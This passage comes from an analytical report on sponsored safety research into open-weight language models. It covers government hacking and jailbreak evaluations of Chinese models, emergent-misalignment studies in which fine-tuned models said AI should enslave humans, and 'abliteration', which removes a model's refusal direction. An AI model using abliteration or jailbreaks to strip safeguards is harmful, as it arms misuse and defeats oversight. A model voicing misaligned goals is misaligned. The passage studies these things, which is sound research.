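| Gemma 4 | Google | 2026 | None known | Gemma Scope and research credits for earlier versions |
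| gpt-oss | OpenAI | August 2025 | Prizes; safety classifiers | Shared funding for the Alignment Project |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | July 2026 | Grants in credits | Grants for work on interactive AI |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | Unclear so soon after release | Shared funding for the Alignment Project |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | August 2026 | None known | Llama Guard, CyberSecEval and Llama grants |
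| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | None known | None known |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | August 2026 | None known | None known |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba | 2026 | None known | Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | None known | None known |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | October 2026 | None known | None known |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | Several versions since 2024 | Prizes at DEF CON in 2024; a safety classifier | None known |

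Only gpt-oss, Inkling and OLMo clearly have their own programs. Google and Meta supported outside work on their earlier models but do not appear to have done the same for Gemma 4 or Muse Glimmer.

The most capable open-weight models don't have sponsored programs. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with seven other open-weight models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest on eight of nine public benchmarks. The comparison left out gpt-oss, the model with the $500,000 contest.

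Some developers took their own precautions instead. Moonshot removed data about hacking from K3.1 Pro's training because it did not want to release weights that would push hacking ability past the existing frontier, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at exploiting security flaws and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Meta assessed Muse Glimmer under its own safety framework, IT-Online reported. Such steps may make a model safer, but outsiders can't tell from them whether the developer missed something.

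Inkling had some outside testing before its release. NVIDIA lists external red teaming among the model's safety checks, along with tests of versions whose refusals the testers had suppressed. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists the permissive Apache 2.0 license, so anyone can now continue this work without asking the company. Hugging Face notes that Muse Glimmer has the same license.

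### Government tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and its British counterpart, UK AISI, publish tests of open-weight models. The models' developers do not appear to have commissioned these tests.

| Date | Tester | Model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | With a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
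| November 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model at its release |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the leading US models |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | As good at hacking as a leading closed model from four months earlier |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Four to seven months behind leading closed models at hacking |

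The tests of GLM-5.2 made the most use of open weights. Z.ai had published no results on hacking, the model's safeguards, or agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its copy worked properly.

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty openly malicious requests for help with hacking. The model refused most of them, even with the most effective of thirty public jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Each task allowed up to 300 turns, and GLM-5.2 never refused. Its refusals depended on whether the request sounded malicious. A developer that published only the first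 test could have made the safeguards look much better than they were.

CAISI also checked Z.ai's commercially useful claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a benchmark that involves rewriting programs in another language. The benchmark is private, so outsiders can't check this result.

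UK AISI and CAISI published test results for Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, a few days before its weights were due. It is unclear whether Moonshot gave them special access. The hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. The network had no active defenders, so success there is weaker evidence that a model could attack a well-protected company.

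Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models that the testers did not name. Small differences on this benchmark deserve some caution, because GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint assessment but 21.4% in CAISI's own report that month.

This assessment came early enough to affect the release of Kimi K3's weights, unlike Google's rerun of Meta's hacking tests. Moonshot released the weights, which was consistent with the finding that models better at hacking already existed.

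It is hard to tell whether the government tests influenced Moonshot's later decision to remove hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training. Moonshot announced the decision in October, about a week after China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, which gave the company another reason to be careful. None of the three Chinese developers appears to have replied publicly to the evaluations.

Testing models like these is becoming fairly cheap. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, the testers tried again a few times until it complied. They did not tune their prompts or tools to the open models, so they probably slightly underestimated what those models can do.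 Private companies can also evaluate new models quickly. Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had evaluated GLM-5.2 within nine days of its release, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

### What governments choose to test

CAISI and UK AISI pay for their own work and choose their own methods, so their tests are much more independent of developers than the sponsored programs are. But governments have priorities too, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used them to argue that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI included OpenAI's gpt-oss in that evaluation, but only as one of four US models for comparison.

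Every evaluation in the table is of a Chinese model. This is partly because most of the capable open-weight models in September 2026 were Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) pointed out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Still, a user of Gemma 4 or Muse Glimmer would learn little from these evaluations about the safety of either model.

CAISI has reported both favorable and unfavorable results for Chinese models, despite the political rivalry between the US and China. In the 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions. But CAISI also reported prominently that none of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2.

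The safeguard comparisons need more care because CAISI tested GLM-5.2's bare weights against US models that still had their companies' filters in place. Some of the difference may come from the filters, and Z.ai's own hosted service might behave differently from the copy CAISI ran. The comparison is reasonable for someone deciding between downloading GLM-5.2 and paying for a US service, but it is less useful for judging how carefully each company trained its model.

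### Emergent misalignment

Independent researchers have also found flaws that nobody was looking for. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with a security hole and did not mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

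The researchers also trained a version on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. This version did not become broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the problem, and the apparent intent behind it seemed to matter.

Betley's team made the discovery on GPT-4o, a closed model, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which gave misaligned answers to the same questions roughly 5% of the time. But outsiders could examine Qwen's internals to find out what the fine-tuning had changed, which they couldn't do with GPT-4o.

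*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) first made the effect easier to study. The researchers replaced the insecure code in the training data with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Qwen models trained on this advice gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent, compared with about two-thirds for the earlier Qwen model. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. In a larger model, the researchers produced it with the smallest possible LoRA correction, in which table B has one column and table A one row.

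In a companion paper, the same group used difference in means, a simple method that outperformed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in AxBench, to find a direction for misaligned answers. Removing this direction sharply reduced misaligned answers, even in models trained on other kinds of bad advice. Training on different kinds of bad advice therefore seems to change models in a similar way, which gives examiners something specific to look for.

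Alibaba does not appear to have sponsored any of this research. Two co-authors of the follow-up papers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind and had helped build Gemma Scope, but they mostly studied a competitor's model, with methods that did not require Google's tools. In August 2026, 18 months after Betley's team published its discovery, Thinking Machines listed the question of why narrow training has broad effects as a grant topic.

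### The direction behind refusals

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from several developers, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They used difference in means to find a direction in each model's activations that separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing this direction made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

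The researchers published this work a month before Google released Gemma Scope. Anyone with the weights can use the same method, including people who want to remove a model's safeguards, a process they call "abliteration".

CAISI now warns about abliteration, the removal of a model's built-in refusals, when it reports how often a model refuses. It tested GLM-5.2 only with its refusals intact, so its results show how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone. A person who removes the refusals first would get more help.

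These discoveries are famous successes, so we can't tell from them how often open models get serious attention. Models that people download and use but nobody examines may far outnumber those that, like Qwen, have been examined.

### Tools that outsiders built themselves

Researchers without an official set of SAEs can train their own. *Llama Scope* (2024), by He, Shu and colleagues, mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, provides 256 of them for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The suite covers all 32 layers, with four kinds of SAE or transcoder per layer, each in two sizes (about 32,000 and 128,000 latents). Ferrando's team used this suite for its tests on Llama.

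A rough calculation shows what a suite of this size costs. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers, so a dictionary of 32,768 latents needs about 268 million weights in its encoder and decoder together, and the larger dictionary needs about 1,074 million. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. For 128 dictionaries of each size and a billion tokens, the total is:

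128 × 6 × (268 million + 1,074 million) × 1 billion ≈ 10²¹ operations

A modern chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second would need about 715 hours. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $1,800. Using 4 billion tokens, the least Google used for any SAE in the first Gemma Scope, would cost about $7,200. The real cost would be higher because the estimate excludes failed experiments, storage, inefficient software and salaries.

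Google's first release took at least 6 × 10²² operations, more than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3. At the same price, that would cost about $110,000. A funded laboratory could therefore afford a suite for one medium-sized model, but few would pay for a release on Google's scale unless many other people would use it.

Outsiders have also started to fill the gap Google left with Gemma 4. Google released the 12-billion-parameter version on June 3, 2026 (Lacombe and Martins, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, 2026). That year, outsiders published Neuron Lens, an interpretability database that covers this model and Qwen 3 8B. Such projects give researchers more choice over what to examine, though each covers only a few models and depends on a small group to maintain it.

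### A comparison that could measure a program's effect

Comparing the number of safety papers about models with and without programs would not isolate the programs' effect, because popular models attract both sponsors' money and researchers. Gemma might have more papers than an obscure model because of Gemma Scope, or because it runs well on a cheap computer and many researchers already know how to use it.

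A better comparison would use the delay between a model's release and the release of its tools. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and the Gemma Scope 2 tools for it that December. Researchers could count safety studies of Gemma 3 in the nine months before the tools came out and the nine months after, and do the same for a model of similar size and age that received no official tools in that period.

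Suppose that Gemma 3 went from 20 studies to 50, and the other model, which had no tools, went from 40 to 60. Comparing only the final counts would hide any effect of the program, because the other model still has more studies. Gemma's increase of 30 would overstate the effect, because interest in both models was growing. If Gemma would have gained as many studies as the other model without the tools, the tools added 10. If it would have grown by the same percentage, it would have reached 30, so the tools added 20. The researchers should choose between these assumptions before they see the results, by checking which one fits the months before the release.

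A comparison of the two models would do better to count confirmed flaws than papers, because a paper that uses Gemma to test a new kind of sparse autoencoder may reveal nothing about Gemma's safety. If the tools drew researchers away from the model without them, that model's count would be too low and the tools' estimated effect too high.

A lottery would give a clearer answer for grants. Suppose a sponsor receives 60 good proposals and can fund 30. It could choose the 30 at random and follow all 60 teams for a year. If 24 of the funded teams finished their studies, and 15 of the unfunded teams finished theirs using other money, the grants were responsible for about nine of the 24 funded studies. The unfunded teams would also show which models people study when the sponsor isn't paying.

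The sponsor would still decide which proposals were good enough to enter the lottery, and a lottery can't measure the effect on people who never applied. But it would add very little burden, since the sponsor has to turn away half of the teams anyway.

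## Do sponsors change which questions and models outsiders study?

The evidence about sponsors' influence is indirect. It comes from medicine and social media research, counts of AI papers, and the reasons researchers give for choosing a model. No developer appears to have awarded safety grants by lottery, and nobody seems to have compared studies of Gemma from before and after its tools came out, either of which would give more direct evidence.

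A sponsor could influence which questions and models outsiders study. It could also bias their findings, so that studies of the same question reach more favorable results when the sponsor pays. Either effect can occur without the other. For example, if every grant went to work on cyberattacks, the results might all be correct, but the model's medical advice might go unchecked.

### How honest studies can mislead a field

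Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how a funder can shift a field's overall findings by backing researchers whose methods already suit it, without influencing any single study.

The main case concerns drugs for irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat, so many doctors expected that suppressing it would prevent heart attacks. In the late 1970s, researchers disagreed about how to test the drugs. A cautious group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks, and drug companies chose to work with them. When Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies canceled his contracts.

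Industry money did not change Morganroth's views, but it helped him publish a great deal and become influential. His quick measure became the default, even among researchers the companies did not fund. In 1989 a large randomized trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they killed tens of thousands of people or more.

Holman and Bruner then simulated a community of 20 honest researchers choosing between two treatments. The better one works 50% of the time and the other 45%. In each round, every researcher runs 50 to 100 trials of the treatment they think is better, then updates that belief using everyone's results. But the researchers measure success in different ways, so the worse treatment looks better to some of them.

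Industry pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the worse treatment appear to work more than 48% of the time. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone who remains. Each remaining researcher's chance of being copied equals their share of all the trials. If all 19 run 75 trials each, everyone has a 5% chance. If industry pays one of them to run 100 more, that person's chance rises to 175 / (175 + 18 × 75), or 11%.

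In the simulation, the more industry spent, the less often the research community settled on the better treatment. When all the researchers used the same method, the money made no difference because industry had nothing to select between. The simulation shows that a sponsor can mislead a field without corrupting anyone, but not how common the problem is.

### A worked example

Suppose two groups test open-weight models for safety flaws. The first uses long, varied attacks and finds a flaw in 60% of its studies. The second runs a standard benchmark and finds a flaw in 20%. Each group completes 50 studies, so together they find flaws in 40 of 100. A sponsor who prefers the second method then pays that group to triple the number of studies it completes.

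| Situation | First group's studies | Second group's studies | Studies that find a flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sponsor's money | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40% |
| The money pays for 100 extra studies | 50 | 150 | 60 | 30% |
| The money draws researchers from the first group | 25 | 75 | 30 | 30% |

In the second row, the share of studies that find a flaw falls from 40% to 30%, even though nobody altered a study. A policymaker who used this share to measure safety would wrongly conclude that the models had improved. But someone who only wanted a list of flaws would be better off, because 60 studies now find one instead of 40. In the third row, the share is also 30%, but fewer studies find a flaw than before. The damage depends partly on whether the sponsor's money adds studies or diverts researchers.

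Independent money does not necessarily fix this. Suppose a public agency pays for 60 more studies after the second row. If it gives them all to the more productive group, the share falls to 28% (72 of 260). If it ignores the sponsored studies when judging productivity, the two groups look equal, so it gives each 30 studies and the share rises to 32% (84 of 260). Holman and Bruner found the same pattern in their simulation. Rewarding the most productive researchers made the community less reliable, while ignoring industry-funded output made it more reliable.

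Among the sponsored programs, grants fit this model best because the sponsor chooses the recipients and can see their proposed methods. Thinking Machines has not named its recipients, so outsiders can't yet check whether it favors methods that find few flaws. OpenAI's contest paid people for finding flaws, so any selection there probably favored methods that find them, though perhaps only the kinds the judges valued.

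Google does not choose who uses Gemma Scope, but releasing it makes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) easier for everyone to use. If researchers used SAEs in place of methods that find more flaws, Gemma would look safer than it is. SAEs did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests, but Google's own researchers published that result and recommended trying simpler methods first.

### Selective publishing and blame

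*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several related ways companies can influence research. One is selective publishing, in which a company releases favorable internal studies and keeps the others private. For example, Facebook employees published a paper on a measure that appeared to reduce hate speech, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper by the company about a measure that failed.

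A company can also choose a study design that is likely to give the answer it wants. Meta's researchers used a loose test of statistical significance when they reported that its platform improved well-being. A later study by Meta and academics found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had stopped using the platform. That result would have passed the looser test, but the researchers used a stricter one this time and did not count it as significant.

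Another approach, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call industrial distraction, is to fund sound research that shifts blame elsewhere. Coca-Cola paid for research on how inactivity contributes to obesity, which drew attention away from sugar. Similarly, technology companies have funded research on why people share false stories, which puts more of the responsibility on users than on platform design.

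Selective publishing and design choices matter most for benchmarks like Meta's, because the company runs the tests before anyone else sees them. Publishing the code limits their effect, since outsiders can rerun the tests under other conditions, as Google did. OpenAI could be selective in its promised report on the contest, but entrants can publish their own findings. Thinking Machines could block a grantee's paper, because its standard terms require approval before publication.

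Safety classifiers could shift blame from a model's developer to the businesses that use the model. If a chatbot built on Llama gives a dangerous answer, Meta can say that the business should have installed its classifier, Llama Guard. This is partly fair, because classifiers stop some harmful replies and the business chose not to use one. But research on better classifiers doesn't explain why the model produced the answer.

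Gemma Scope could have a similar effect by drawing attention to Gemma and away from Gemini, Google's proprietary family of models. There is no sign that Google intended this, and outsiders couldn't have examined Gemini's activations anyway.

It is also harder for a company to control research on open-weight models than research on social media, where researchers often depend on the platform for data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want to ban collaboration with industry, because it can give researchers data they could not otherwise get.

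### Which social media topics attract industry ties?

In a later study, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern in the topics of 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They counted a paper as tied to industry if any author had recently worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. About half the papers had such ties.

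The researchers sorted the papers into five topics. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. Papers on platforms received about twice as many citations each, but there were about half as many of them. If citations are a fair guide, a lack of interest among scientists doesn't explain why there were fewer papers on platforms.

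This is what one would expect if companies paid researchers to study users instead of platforms, but the study can't show that they did. Companies may have found researchers who already studied users (industrial selection), or researchers may have changed topics when money became available (redirection). The published papers would look the same in either case. Ten percent of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of industry funding and collaboration.

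### How much AI research do companies fund?

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues searched the acknowledgments of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences for company funding. The share that acknowledged it was 0.6% in 1998, 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

| Acknowledged funding, 2018–2022 | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
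|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or nonprofit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

Company-funded papers are cited more, but this may be partly because companies choose researchers who are already successful. Some company-funded papers also introduce software that thousands of other papers then cite. The correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133. Gnewuch and colleagues interpret this as funding explaining 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the correct share is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%.

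They also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no funding. These figures match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. Dividing it by the number of papers favors small groups. For example, four papers with 4, 3, 2 and 1 citations have an h-index of 2, which is 50% of the number of papers. Eight papers, two with each of those citation counts, have an h-index of 3, which is only 38%, although the papers are no worse. The medians are therefore a better guide.

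The differences in subject were small. Company-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for papers with none. All three groups had the same four most cited fields, though company-funded papers leaned slightly more toward linguistics. But these fields are too broad to show whether sponsors influence which questions researchers study, because a study that finds a flaw in Gemma and one that makes Gemma faster might both count as linguistics.

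The data also end in 2022, before Purple Llama, Gemma Scope, the gpt-oss contest or Thinking Machines' grants existed. Even a newer count of funding acknowledgments would miss most of Gemma Scope's influence, because researchers who download a free tool receive no money from its developer.

### Ties that papers don't mention

Acknowledgments also omit much ordinary funding. In the social media study, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found industry ties for 49% of papers, but a tie was apparent from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie recent enough to fall under the journal's disclosure rules.

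The same thing has happened in AI policy. In 2024, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which called for strong evidence before governments commit to far-reaching rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that five of them had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. A note later added to the article states that several authors had unlisted affiliations but doesn't name the authors or companies.

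A reader weighing advice about regulating open models would want to know that one of the article's authors held a senior job at a company that released them. Undisclosed ties also make it harder to measure any influence on findings, because a study with one would wrongly count as independent. These ties don't prove that the article was wrong, and Casper and colleagues were arguing against its position.

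### Do free tools affect the choice of model?

Some researchers say directly that a sponsor's tools influenced which model they studied. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England tested whether language models treat Black and White mortgage applicants equally. They gave the Gemma Scope 2 tools as one reason for using the 12-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3. Their most important reason was that the model had been trained to follow instructions and avoid bias, and they also liked its size and grasp of credit risk, so they might have chosen it without the tools.

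Free tools can also make one model in a comparison easier to study. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied how three chat models represent harmful requests in eight languages. They used Google's SAEs for all 42 layers of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 but trained their own for Llama's 32 layers and Qwen's 28. A team without the money or skill to train 60 SAEs might have studied only Gemma.

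This convenience may have made the comparison less reliable. The first Gemma Scope included SAEs trained on the chat model at only three layers, so most of the 42 must have come from the base model. Their design also differed from that of the SAEs Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained. The researchers found that harm and language were largely separate in Gemma but mixed in the later layers of Llama and Qwen. Some of that difference may come from the SAEs rather than the models. Training the same kind of SAE for all three models would have been a fairer test, but the researchers could not then have used Google's free ones.

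Popular models can also attract more research because they are already popular. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) focused mainly on Gemma 3 with Gemma Scope 2, to examine the models, SAEs and labels that people actually use. This was a sensible choice for an audit, but it also added another paper to the research on Gemma.

No one seems to have counted how many interpretability papers use each current model, or how many chose it for its tools. Research can also concentrate on one model for other reasons, as it did with BERT, which Google released in 2018. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on how language models represent grammar, found that 30% of the results concerned BERT and 58% concerned BERT or one of its variants. The review attributes this to BERT's early release, strong performance and usefulness for many questions. Even if Gemma dominated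 interpretability research, that would therefore not be enough to show that Gemma Scope was the cause.

Trends across scientific research suggest that sponsored programs are not the main influence on model choice. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) counted the language models used in scientific papers. Among papers that used a single family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight one in 2026. The recent growth in open-weight use came from Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, while the use of Llama fell from 2025 to 2026, despite Meta's safety tools and grants. Location also mattered. After adjustment for other differences, 37.1% of papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no known link to China. But most of these papers were not about safety, and a free set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) matters much more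 to someone who studies a model's internals than to someone who uses the model to sort survey answers.

### Results the sponsors would not have wanted

Sponsored tools have several times produced results that embarrass their makers, which should be rare if the tools strongly biased findings. Tripathy and Buckmann gave Gemma 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for the applicant's name, which suggested either a Black or a White person. The model approved both groups at the same rate, but inside the model the difference between the groups grew from layer to layer. Adding this difference to the model's activations at certain layers reversed nearly all of its decisions in some conditions. The researchers also made the model consistently biased by fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 numbers in a single layer.

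This is awkward for Google, which trained Gemma to avoid stereotypes, and it could matter to a bank that checks only a model's decisions. The researchers repeated their main tests on Llama and Qwen, so the problem isn't limited to Gemma. Gemma Scope 2 may have helped draw them to Gemma, but its SAEs did not help them find the source of the bias. The successful test used the average difference between the two groups, which doesn't require an SAE.

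Outsiders have also used Gemma Scope to show that SAEs are poor at steering, and the winners of OpenAI's contest found a flaw in the company's commercial models. Later researchers can still cite such results once they are public. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), for instance, cites both AxBench and Google DeepMind's own disappointing results.

Shared tools also make it easier to settle disagreements, as in the dispute over AxBench's steering results. But teams that use the same tools also share any faults in them, so a misleading label on Neuronpedia can mislead every team that relies on it. One safeguard is to repeat a study with another group's SAEs, as *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* did on Llama to check whether its findings held for a different model family.

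These examples are good evidence that sponsors don't control what outsiders find, but weaker evidence about the average study, because embarrassing results attract attention. In medicine, researchers have compared many sponsored and unsponsored studies of similar products, and the sponsored ones tend to report better results. Nobody appears to have made a similar comparison for open-weight models.

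### Cheap questions and expensive ones

The evidence that sponsors influence topics is stronger, partly because tools and credits reduce some obstacles to research and not others. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. Researchers in every discipline compared thought studies of people were more useful than their current practice reflected. They named lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money and difficulty finding participants.

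One interviewee estimated that a computational study costs less than $1,000 per paper. Another had planned a $300,000 study of how people's brains respond when they work with AI, but had to abandon it after losing a grant. Tinker credits worth $50,000 could cover the computing for about fifty computational papers, but they couldn't pay participants in the brain study. Gemma Scope helps researchers study Gemma's activations, but not how the model affects users such as lonely teenagers.

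Many researchers would favor computational work even without sponsors. Some of the people Bo and colleagues interviewed had academic advisers who discouraged them from studying people. The survey drew mostly on a single conference, so it may not represent the whole field. Sponsors can also encourage studies of people by giving cash, as Thinking Machines did in its separate grants for interactive AI, which included enough to pay participants.

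## What can a sponsor still control or withdraw once the weights are public?

After publishing a model's weights, a sponsor can still stop updating the model and any tools and test questions it shared, keep its training records private, and decide not to publish its next model. It can't take back copies that people have already saved. Its influence over researchers depends partly on what it can still withhold, because those who expect to need its help again have a reason not to annoy it.

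| Item | What outsiders keep | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every downloaded copy | Stop hosting the model, or keep the next one closed |
| Research tools, such as Gemma Scope | The files and the right to share them | Make none for the next model |
| Published tests, such as CyberSecEval | The code and questions | Stop fixing bugs and adding harder questions |
| Computing credits | Results and models already downloaded | End the service or raise its prices |
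| Training data and development records | Whatever the developer published | Keep the rest private |
| Records of how people use the model | Usually nothing | Study the logs from its own service |
| Stronger internal models | Nothing | Use, test and change them in private |

Not even the developer has complete records of how people use an open-weight model, because private copies don't report back.

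A permanent copy of the weights is also of limited use without the hardware to run or retrain the model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an 816-billion-parameter model that runs on Apple desktop computers. The weights would take up about 408 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte per parameter, a common way to save memory. Retraining every parameter typically needs about 16 bytes each, because the computer must also store the corrections and their running averages. That comes to about 13,000 gigabytes, or the memory of more than 160 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A university group might be able to query this model on its own equipment but would probably need computing credits from someone else to retrain it fully.

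### Three precedents from Facebook

Long before Purple Llama, Meta ran programs for outsiders who wanted to study Facebook, but it kept control of the platform.

Social Science One gave academics data about the web links people shared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that researchers waited almost two years for the data. Several papers had already used it when someone discovered that many users were missing and that their absence was related to their politics.

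Suppose a platform has 500 politically active users, 100 of whom shared a false story, and 500 other users, 20 of whom shared it. The true sharing rate is 12%. If half of the active users are missing from the data, the measured rate is 9.3% (70 of 750). If half of the others are missing instead, it is 14.7% (110 of 750). A researcher who doesn't know which users are missing can't tell whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

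Nothing suggests that Meta left out the users on purpose, but the researchers had no other data to check Meta's against. Open weights are easier to check. Two laboratories can confirm they have the same file by comparing checksums, short codes that change if any part of the file changes. They can also rerun the developer's published tests, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. A developer's claims about its unpublished training data are still as hard to verify as Facebook's link data was.

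Researchers widely used CrowdTangle, a tool that showed how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, until Meta closed it in 2024. It depended on Meta's servers and a constant supply of new posts, so nobody could keep a working copy. X went further and told some researchers who had used its data to delete all of it or pay $42,000 a month. Downloaded copies of Gemma Scope and Llama Guard keep working whatever Google or Meta decides, but Thinking Machines could close Tinker as Meta closed CrowdTangle.

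The third precedent is a group of studies on how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. In some experiments, people stopped using the platforms or saw posts chronologically instead of in an order chosen by an algorithm. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed that the outside academics had "full operational and intellectual independence".

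Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project for three years and spent more than 500 hours in its meetings. Interviewed by Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy but said the academics had "independence by permission". He did not think other companies should copy the arrangement.

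The academics took no money from Meta, and they had the final say on methods and interpretation of the results. But Meta paid for the research and kept the raw data. The academics could check code and watch Meta's staff run it on a shared screen, but they could not analyze individual users' data on their own computers. Meta could refuse a study design for privacy or legal reasons, and it didn't let the academics invent new features to test, such as one that might reduce polarization.

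Meta refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After the journal *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said that network data would have been possible. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had been withholding information or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

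Meta also influenced which results the public saw first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects, and many of the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarization. The experiments were also the quickest studies to analyze, so Wagner did not consider the recommendation proof of a strategy.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period. They compare this to fitting factories with air filters only while someone is measuring the pollution. The researchers' papers did not mention the measures when published, so reviewers could not account for them.

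A developer can't do this to a downloaded model, which stays the same throughout a study. A researcher with the weights also doesn't need anyone's consent to try an unusual experiment or to publish the most damaging result first. But someone studying Gemma's training still faces the problem the former employees described. They have to rely on what Google chooses to reveal, and may not know exactly what to ask.

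### Meta's move from Llama to Muse

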